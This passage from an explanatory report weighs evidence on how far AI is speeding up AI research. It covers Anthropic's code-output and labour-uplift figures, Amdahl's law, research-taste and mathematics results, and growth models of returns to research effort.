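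Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part in this survey, and over a third of the sample were academics and doctoral students, whose work may not resemble work at an AI laboratory. The survey cannot refute Anthropic's fourfold figure, because Anthropic's researchers had a newer model and more experience with agents. But it does show that the same people can give a much larger number when asked about speed than when asked about value.

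Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a post titled *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*. The post calls for an outside body to interview employees, managers and leaders, and for companies to use a common method. METR also recommends asking managers, who may judge their staff's output more accurately than the staff do.

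### Amdahl's law

Even an accurate measure of coding speed would not be a measure of research speed. Suppose a research project takes one unit of time, and coding takes up a fraction p of it. If AI makes coding s times as fast, the coding takes p/s and everything else still takes 1 − p. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, Amdahl's law says the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s is. If coding takes three days of a ten-day project, making it ten times as fast shortens the project to 7.3 days, a speed-up of 1.37. Infinitely fast coding would shorten it to seven days, a speed-up of only 1.43.

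| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that share goes 10 times as fast | Speed-up if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.90 | 20 |

One reply is that the share will rise above 30 per cent as agents take on more than coding. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. Progress on the last few tasks raises the maximum speed-up most. Moving the share from 90 to 95 per cent doubles it, while moving from 30 to 35 per cent raises it by less than a tenth.

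Automation can also create new work for people. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as staff produced more code. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. In a test on past changes, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This reduces the checking people have to do, but catching the other two thirds would still have required a better reviewer, more tests or a person.

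Another reply is that researchers reorganise their work when code becomes easy to produce, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same. If every research result needed a fixed amount of code, and coding took 30 per cent of researchers' time, instant coding would let them produce 1.43 times as many results and so 1.43 times as much code. Even if coding took half their time, code output could only double. Anthropic's engineers wrote eight times as much code, so they must have been writing far more of it for each result.

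Some of that extra code could be valuable. A researcher might build three versions of a method instead of choosing one in advance, or write a tool to inspect data they would previously have examined by hand. Some of it could also be longer code that does the same job, or tools nobody needs. How much AI helped Anthropic's researchers depends largely on how much of the extra code was useful.

### From eight times the code to labour uplift

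Kwa (2026), in a note published by METR, uses the eightfold figure to estimate labour uplift, the factor by which AI raises the research work that staff get done. The simplest version uses a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard economic formula for combining two inputs:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI multiplies code by eight and leaves the amount of other work unchanged, labour uplift is 8^β. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values people said were reasonable when asked, and gets an uplift of 2.83. With β at 0.3, the uplift would be 1.87. That is above the Amdahl limit of 1.43 because, in this formula, people can get more research done by using more code for each result, though each extra line helps less than the one before.

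The formula makes an assumption about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, as Amdahl's law assumes. Cobb–Douglas is the case σ = 1, and at higher values code can more easily replace other work. For values other than 1, Kwa uses a more general formula in which g is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding:

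labour uplift = [β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ − 1))

growth in code = g^σ / (labour uplift)^(σ − 1)

Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, but the growth in code is known to be eight, so Kwa can solve for the rest. With β at one half, the results are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
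| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI makes each hour of coding far more productive. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up per hour is enough. The two effects almost cancel out, so the estimated labour uplift hardly changes with σ, the elasticity of substitution. Kwa points out that this is a mathematical coincidence. Eight is close to e² (about 7.4), the point at which a small change in σ has almost no effect on the estimate.

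This does not happen with the 45-fold figure. Putting 45 into the same formulas gives a labour uplift of 3.7, 6.7 or 12.2 for the three values of σ in the table, and even the lowest uplift would require an hour of coding to produce about 550 times as much. Even if Anthropic had measured both figures in the same way, readers could infer much less about research from the later one without knowing how staff now spend their time.

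All these estimates treat a new line of code as equal to an old one. In METR's first trial, the ten developers for whom a comparison was possible wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a wide margin of error. If Anthropic's code has become longer by the same factor, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. Kwa combines this with a model in which AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, and gets a labour uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Researchers may also spend more time coding than is useful, because working with agents is fun.

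Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 covers only AI's help with code. If AI also made other research work 1.3 times as productive, the simplest estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Nate Rush, a METR colleague who worked on the 2025 trial, thinks Kwa draws too much from a single measure. Rush suggests the code may be 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it may have very little value, which would leave only about 2.5 times as much useful code. The simplest formula would then give a labour uplift of 1.6. Redwood Research has likewise guessed that engineers would gain less than a factor of two even with AI writing 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. A reader objected that good organisations hold developers responsible for the quality of what they commit, which would keep out much of the worst code.

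Kwa and Rush disagree less than they first appear to, because both estimate that the gain in research work is far smaller than the gain in lines of code. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by sampling its own code and recording how researchers divide their time. Working out how much labour uplift speeds up overall progress also requires an estimate of how much computing power contributes.

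### Lambert's case against a fast takeoff

Nathan Lambert's essay "Lossy self-improvement", in Interconnects, accepts that AI is automating engineering and expects it to take over much basic model research too. But Lambert rejects a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Lambert argues that this would require recursive self-improvement to continue, to produce a larger gain with each new model, and to lose no efficiency along the way. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three conditions, making progress closer to linear than exponential.

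Part of the friction arises because agents can automate only narrow research. An agent can work on a single score, such as a model's error on a set of test data, but a general model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert estimates that the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance accounts for more than 90 per cent of the challenge in doing well at post-training, the stage after a model's main training run. Lambert also recalls that AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs, caused excitement between 2017 and 2022 but never changed Lambert's own job.

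Lambert also applies Amdahl's law to the diminishing returns from extra agents. If a tenth of the work depends on the judgement of a few leading researchers, adding agents can't make the whole more than ten times as fast. Finally, people decide who gets chips, and Lambert doubts that a company would let agents use billions of dollars' worth of computing power to run experiments from start to finish without human involvement.

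Anthropic's experience supports much of this. An eightfold increase in code seems to have led to perhaps two or three times as much research work. Human review became a bottleneck, which is consistent with Lambert's argument. Anthropic also describes a surge in new ideas, tools and simulations, far more than its staff can pursue.

The data fit less well with Lambert's view that better infrastructure brings a fixed improvement. A fixed gain would raise output only once, but code per engineer rose in every quarter for which Anthropic's figures are comparable. Newer models made much of that increase possible. However, this does not show that the loop is self-sustaining, because Anthropic's human researchers and its growing supply of chips also helped to produce those models. A series of separate gains, each from a new model, would produce the same pattern.

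AutoML is also a poor guide to current agents because it searched among options that people had defined, whereas engineers can now give Claude a vague problem and let it find the method. One Anthropic employee reported in 2026 that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. Lambert agrees that engineers' jobs are changing, so the dispute is over whether the best researchers' work will change in the same way.

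Much of the friction Lambert describes arises because people cannot supervise enough agents or review enough code. Human-level AI research effort would remove those limits, but not the shortage of chips or the difficulty of making many improvements work together. The number of lines merged doesn't measure how close AI is to that level, because an engineer can merge eight times as many lines while a person still chooses every research question.

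## Tests of whether AI can find research advances

Some of the advances behind today's AI systems took very little code. Researchers spent most of their effort choosing what to try and testing whether it worked, so faster coding alone would have saved only some of their time.

### What past advances consisted of

Today's frontier models all use the transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. Transformers replaced designs such as the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. That makes poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. In a transformer, each token draws directly on other tokens. The model turns every token into a query, a key and a value, each of them a list of numbers, and combines them in one step:

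attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Multiplying the queries Q by the keys K gives a score for how relevant each token is to every other. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of a key, keeps the scores in a workable range. Softmax then turns them into weights that add up to one, which are used to take a weighted average of the values V. A programmer can write this in a few lines. Researchers had already been adding attention to translation models that read token by token, and the new idea was to drop the token-by-token reading. Nobody could be sure in advance that such a model would learn as well as the earlier ones. Vaswani and colleagues found out by training many versions, with different sizes and ways of marking word order.

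Adopting a better scaling law takes even less code, because a laboratory changes only two numbers, the size of its model and the amount of training text. A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as it gets more training compute, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a laboratory would make its model about 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) had to train more than 400 models before concluding, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. Researchers call this Chinchilla scaling, after a model they built.

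Developers train reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a problem several times, a program marks each answer, and training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the successful attempts. For many mathematics problems, the program only has to compare two numbers. Guo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, settled on this scheme after more elaborate ones, such as grading each step of the reasoning, gave disappointing results. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls that OpenAI first became confident of scaling up such training in mid-2023, through a project called RLSlow, more than a year before the company released its first reasoning model.

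Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated how much progress came from a few ideas like these. An earlier study estimated that algorithmic efficiency in language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues replaced modern components of a small transformer with older ones and measured how much more training compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the modern components reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Their savings also overlapped, so all the changes since the LSTM together reduced compute by a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

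The transformer itself behaved differently. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. If the part of the error that training can remove is proportional to C^(−a) for an LSTM and C^(−b) for a transformer, where C is training compute, then the factor saved by switching grows as:

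saving ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If b is larger, the saving grows whenever a laboratory buys more chips, even without new ideas.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the training runs of 2023 and estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 352, and Chinchilla scaling cut it by another 3.7. Improvements that work equally well at every scale contributed a factor of 2.6. Together the three factors multiply to roughly 3,400. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied gains into sums. These figures depend heavily on the extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3. The experiments left out improvements in training data, and the period studied ends before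 reasoning models. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that the researchers were trying to explain.

If the estimates are roughly right, a workforce that could make only small improvements whose benefits do not grow with scale would have missed most of the gain. However, the transformer's advantage grew for years after 2017 because engineers kept making larger training runs work. Anthropic similarly argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude does well. That argument is strongest while computing power keeps growing. If the stock of chips were fixed, the savings from old ideas would stop growing too, and laboratories would depend more on new ones.

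### Tests from easy to hard

The tests below run from work with a fixed goal to work in which AI chooses what to investigate. Anthropic published all the results except the debugging result, which comes from Chan and colleagues.

| Task | Human comparison | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a given training program | 4 times as fast after four to eight hours | About 52 times as fast |
| Reproduce a published paper from its code and data | None; the paper's results are the standard | Close to 100% |
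| Debug problems from OpenAI's research | Experienced researchers succeed in hours or days | GPT-6 fails some tasks |
| Choose the next research step | The researcher's actual choice | AI's choice judged better in 64% of cases |
| Find a method for an open safety problem | 23% of the possible gain | 97% of the possible gain |

In the speed test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold by April 2026. The human benchmark is the time a skilled researcher would need to reach a fourfold speed-up, but a person may eventually be able to do far better than that.

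Such scores also depend on how much waste the original code contains. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) discusses a public contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, in which people had already removed most of the waste. An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the contest's record of 2.59 seconds by about 23 per cent. Even a large speedup in one component may shorten a whole training run only slightly. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one important operation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent.

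CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published study by rerunning its code on its data. Success rates rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly 100 per cent fifteen months later. A researcher needs this skill, but in CORE-Bench somebody else has already chosen the question, designed the experiment and written the code.

Debugging research is harder because nobody supplies a correct version to compare with. The failures that Chan and colleagues mention come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These failures are striking because the same model scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. One likely reason for the difference is that someone solving a mathematics problem is told what to find, whereas a training run may disappoint because of a fault in the data, the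 code or the chips, or because the idea was bad. Models can do well when the fault is easier to recognise. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging setting in about two hours, when an engineer would normally have needed two to three days. Claude could test each possible cause by checking whether the jobs still crashed.

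### Tests of research taste

To test how well Claude models choose the next step in research, Anthropic collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour. The models saw only the work up to that point and proposed what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

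Anthropic acknowledges that it deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice had gone badly, so the 64 per cent does not mean that Claude has better research taste than Anthropic's staff. On these moments, a score of 50 per cent would put Claude well below the same researchers on an ordinary day. With 129 cases, sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way. The judge might also favour proposals that resemble what Claude would have done. The improvement between models is better evidence than the score, because every model was tested on the same moments.

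Chan and colleagues cite Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), who found that language models can sometimes predict better than human experts which AI research ideas will work. A laboratory could use such predictions to rank ideas before using compute to test them. However, a model that ranks other people's ideas well may still propose poor ones.

Anthropic tested proposals more directly in April 2026. It gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed the experiments and shared their findings. Anthropic scored them on a scale between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers:

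share recovered = (result − weak performance) / (strong performance − weak performance)

Two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in about a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 worth of compute. If the two people worked ordinary weeks, the agents had around ten times as many hours. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents showed originality within the test, but their solution was partly specific to it.

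Lu and colleagues (2026) describe an automated system that came up with its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops accept more tentative work than main conferences do, and passing review is a much smaller achievement than changing how laboratories train models.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Globaia, METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training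 entirely on its own.

### How Anthropic arrived at 26 per cent

Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026 concerns who does the company's everyday work, whereas these tests measure whether AI can find research advances. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as a way for the public to follow how far AI is building its own next version.

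*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its model development. Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks. It arranged these in a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model used the findings to rate AI's involvement on a six-level scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises. Anthropic describes such work as led by Claude.

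None of the work reached AL5. More than 90 per cent was at least a collaboration between people and AI. The share led by Claude had been below 1 per cent in February, but the underlying change may be smaller than the increase since then suggests. If many kinds of task had been just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all to AL4 at once.

The ratings are the weakest part of the method. A separate copy of Claude can catch careless mistakes, but it may share the first copy's blind spots, including any tendency to overrate what Claude contributed. Written records are also likely to miss decisions that researchers make in conversation, some of which may be among the most important. Anthropic could check the ratings by having researchers rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's answers. It plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor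 such measurements.

Even if accurate, the 26 per cent figure would not measure a share of research value, because choosing the design of the next model and cleaning a data file may both count as tasks despite having very different consequences. If the tasks led by Claude had previously taken 26 per cent of researchers' time and now took none, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of 1.35 times.

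### New ideas in mathematics

In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that language models had memorised a vast amount of knowledge but, as far as Patel knew, had not made a single discovery. METR quotes the remark to show how recently this seemed true. The claim is no longer defensible after the mathematical results of autumn 2026.

Mathematicians had tried for more than 160 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude and Levent Alpöge could not have proved it just by copying known arguments. Because Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the work, the proof is evidence of what a mathematician and an AI can discover together. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

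The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is closer to AI research because it consists of a new algorithm. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. Much faster algorithms were already known, but the hypothesis held that every algorithm would need at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. The new algorithm takes 2^o(n) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Many results in computer science relied on the assumption that this was impossible.

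OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October 2026, with a computer-checked proof. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. This suggests the AI had found an idea that people could understand and condense, rather than merely working through an enormous number of cases. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes an internal Claude model finding the core of such an algorithm ten days before OpenAI's release, with no human input.

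OpenAI's work on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, overturned another long-standing expectation. The standard fast method takes about n log n operations for n data points. In October, Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) covered AI-generated algorithms that needed very slightly fewer. In November, OpenAI showed that the best possible algorithm of the standard kind takes about n√(log n) operations, as Andreas Maier explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026). For a million data points, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the count falls by a factor of around 4.5 if constant factors are ignored. In a real program, those factors and the time spent moving data could cancel the gain.

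Together these results are strong evidence that AI can find new ideas, including ideas that experts had missed for decades. They are weaker evidence that AI can choose its own research questions, since people had posed all three problems long before. When a problem is famous, people also know in advance that a solution would matter. METR warns that human expertise can enter through the choice of problem, the model's training and the checking of its answers, even when the request is simple. The request was simple in earlier work on the Riemann hypothesis, for example, where an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it.

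### When tests are costly and noisy

A proof checker can determine with little effort whether a proof is correct. Experiments in AI research are less conclusive, because two training runs of the same model can differ by chance, and an improvement in a small model may disappear in a large one.

Suppose that one idea in a hundred improves a model, and that 90 per cent of the good ideas and 5 per cent of the others pass a small experiment. Out of 1,000 ideas, 9 good ones and about 50 bad ones will pass, so about 85 per cent of the ideas that pass are worthless. An AI workforce that produced ten times as many ideas would also produce ten times as many false successes. Running an independent second test on the ideas that passed would leave about eight good ones and two or three bad ones. In mathematics, a proof checker makes this second test unnecessary.

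Repeating small experiments doesn't help when they are wrong in the same way every time. Kaplan and colleagues' recommendation about model size was such an error. Gundlach and colleagues report that later researchers traced it partly to the models' small size and to leaving some parameters out of the count. Leading experts had made the mistake, and correcting it took two years and hundreds of larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that some methods may make small models worse and large ones better. A laboratory that tested only on small models would discard these methods.

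There are good reasons to expect some of AI's mathematical ability to carry over to AI research. A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it leads towards the theorem, so anyone searching for a long proof has to judge which intermediate results are worth pursuing. That judgment is a form of research taste. Chan and colleagues point out that AI research takes place mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success, so agents can quickly test whether a change helps. They also note that researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments, and that more research might make these extrapolations more reliable.

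The carry-over should therefore be greatest for work such as making a program faster, where tests take little compute and their results apply equally at every scale, and least for new architectures or training methods whose advantage appears only in large models. According to Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the second kind of work produced most of the past gain in efficiency.

### Have discoveries sped up?

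If AI were already making research much more productive, the public record of discoveries might show it. In August 2026, METR plotted every relevant series it could find and looked for a change in pace around January 2026, whether or not anyone had credited AI. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR expects some mistakes remain.

The clearest acceleration was in security flaws:

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in part of 2026 |
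|---|---|---|
| cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

The disclosures credit AI for 15 of the 36 flaws in cURL but only about 1 per cent of Microsoft's, so some of the increase may have other causes. A count of flaws, like a count of lines of code, also doesn't measure how much each one matters. The security firm VulnCheck found that the number of disclosed flaws rose 45 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to exploit rose only 10 per cent.

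METR judged that mathematics had probably accelerated somewhat. Monthly submissions of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, though more papers need not mean more discoveries. AI had also helped to solve three problems from five well-known lists. At the time, it had solved nothing on David Hilbert's list of 1900 or among the Millennium Prize Problems, both of which include the Riemann hypothesis. This evidence from solved problems has since become much stronger.

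METR examined seven optimisation series and found no clear acceleration in any. The most relevant is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible. Training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, and the five improvements credited to AI account for a fairly small share of that. The chess program Stockfish has kept improving by about 50 rating points a year, with no gain credited to AI. The algorithms for 3-SAT and the Fourier transform came later and were not part of either contest. They show that AI can discover algorithms, but not that it has sped up the training of models.

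This is some evidence against the view that AI succeeds wherever results are easy to check, since anyone can time a nanoGPT run and compare it with the record. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws than on using it for optimisation, or that optimisation may be harder for language models. Also, old software contains many undiscovered flaws, and finding one doesn't make the next much harder to find, whereas a new speed record has to improve on everything that earlier competitors discovered.

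Secrecy may also hide some of the acceleration. A company that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason to keep it secret, whereas a company that finds a software flaw has to tell the software's maker before the flaw can be fixed. Companies do announce some gains. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored a training process that made text generation more than 15 per cent more efficient. Anthropic also limits how much the public version of its Fable 5 model will help with building frontier models, so competitors in public contests may have weaker assistance than the company's own researchers. Slow progress in those contests is therefore only weak evidence that AI contributes little inside the companies.

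## Growth models and estimates of diminishing returns

If AI could find research advances as well as people can, whether progress sped up would depend on how fast research effort grew relative to the difficulty of finding further advances. Economists already have an equation for this relationship, because other industries also need more and more research to keep improving at the same pace.

### The growth equation

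The economist Charles Jones published the underlying model in 1995. Applied to AI, and leaving out a constant that only sets the units, it is:

rate of improvement = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and the rate of improvement is how much A rises in a given time. L is research labour, the number of researchers working on better methods.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much improvement. If λ is 0.6, they produce only about 1.5 times as much, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly advances get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team improves A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same amount to A every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks.

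Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, growth slows as A rises. AI could change this because better methods can also add researchers. Suppose AI workers do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets the laboratory run twice as many of them. L then rises in step with A. Replacing L with A gives:

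growth rate of A = A^λ / A^β = A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as A rises only if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, exceed 1. This ratio is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

A small difference in λ can change the outcome. In the table, β is fixed at 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency is assumed to take six months.

| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.4 |
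|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, r | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Change in growth rate with each doubling of A | up 7% | none | down 7% |
| Time taken by the tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 6 months | 11.2 months |
| Time taken by all ten doublings | 3.7 years | 5 years | 7 years |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand, roughly the increase in effective compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Even in the case where progress fades, efficiency doubles ten times in seven years without any new chips. So when r is near 1, the initial speed of progress matters more over the first few years than whether progress accelerates.

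The cases diverge completely over a longer period. With λ at 0.6, each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take about seven and a half years, which is impossible for any real system. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth to infinity also requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to fall rapidly towards zero. It identifies a class of growth that economic models tend to leave out, which is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

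The assumption that L rises exactly in step with A is a simplification. A laboratory could use better training methods both to run more AI workers and to make each one more capable, so research effort might more than double when efficiency doubles. Chan and colleagues calculate that if efficiency kept improving at its current pace after full automation, the AI workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

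### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ or β separately. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate while the workforce has also grown, the extra labour must have just offset the extra difficulty. This means that λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

If efficiency doubles every eight months and research effort doubles every twelve, for example, r is 1.5.

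*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) provides the best-known evidence of diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues summarise it as finding that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed substantially more research labour to keep up the same rate of progress. This is strong evidence that β is positive in those fields, but it does not show that r is below 1, because advances also get harder to find in the accelerating column of the table. In agriculture, better crops did not increase the number of plant breeders, so nothing in the research itself offset the growing difficulty.

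Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely than if ideas stayed equally easy to find. How much less likely depends on how much research effort each advance adds.

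Estimates for software are more relevant to the question. Tadepalli (2026) compares several of them in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The earliest, by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024), is for computer chess. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew on several kinds of AI for Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) studied computer vision. Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates accompany *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

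| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r across three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at those levels and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so that a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. That timing depends on more than r. In the example above, where r is also 1.2, a tenfold rise takes almost seven years. For it to take a year and a half, progress would have to start faster, or λ would have to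 exceed β by more than 0.1.

Eth and Davidson's range is wide partly because efficiency has improved at very different speeds across kinds of AI. Image-recognition systems took about 16 months to become twice as efficient to train, while systems that played Go took four. For language models, Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight months. The amount of text that a dollar buys from these models had been doubling about every 3.6 months, but part of that gain came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They chose six months as the doubling time for efficiency in both training and running the models.

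### Why the data are weak

Estimates of efficiency growth differ even for language models alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists five, ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. It also cites estimates that staff numbers at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year. Combining the two sets of estimates gives a very wide spread of values for r.

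| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r if research effort doubles yearly | r if it triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Main training run, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Main training run, models from 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| All software, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| All software, higher estimate | 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

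Research effort is also hard to measure. A company's total headcount includes people who do no research, and it gives a newly hired engineer the same weight as the person who chooses the research direction. Laboratories were also acquiring chips quickly, so some of the progress these estimates attribute to staff may have come from running more experiments. If so, the estimates overstate what additional researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

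The history is short, too. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024, or four- to ninefold in total. Predicting the output of millions of AI workers from that experience assumes that λ stays the same far outside the observed range. Steady trends also do not allow researchers to estimate λ and β separately, although the speed of any acceleration depends on the difference between them.

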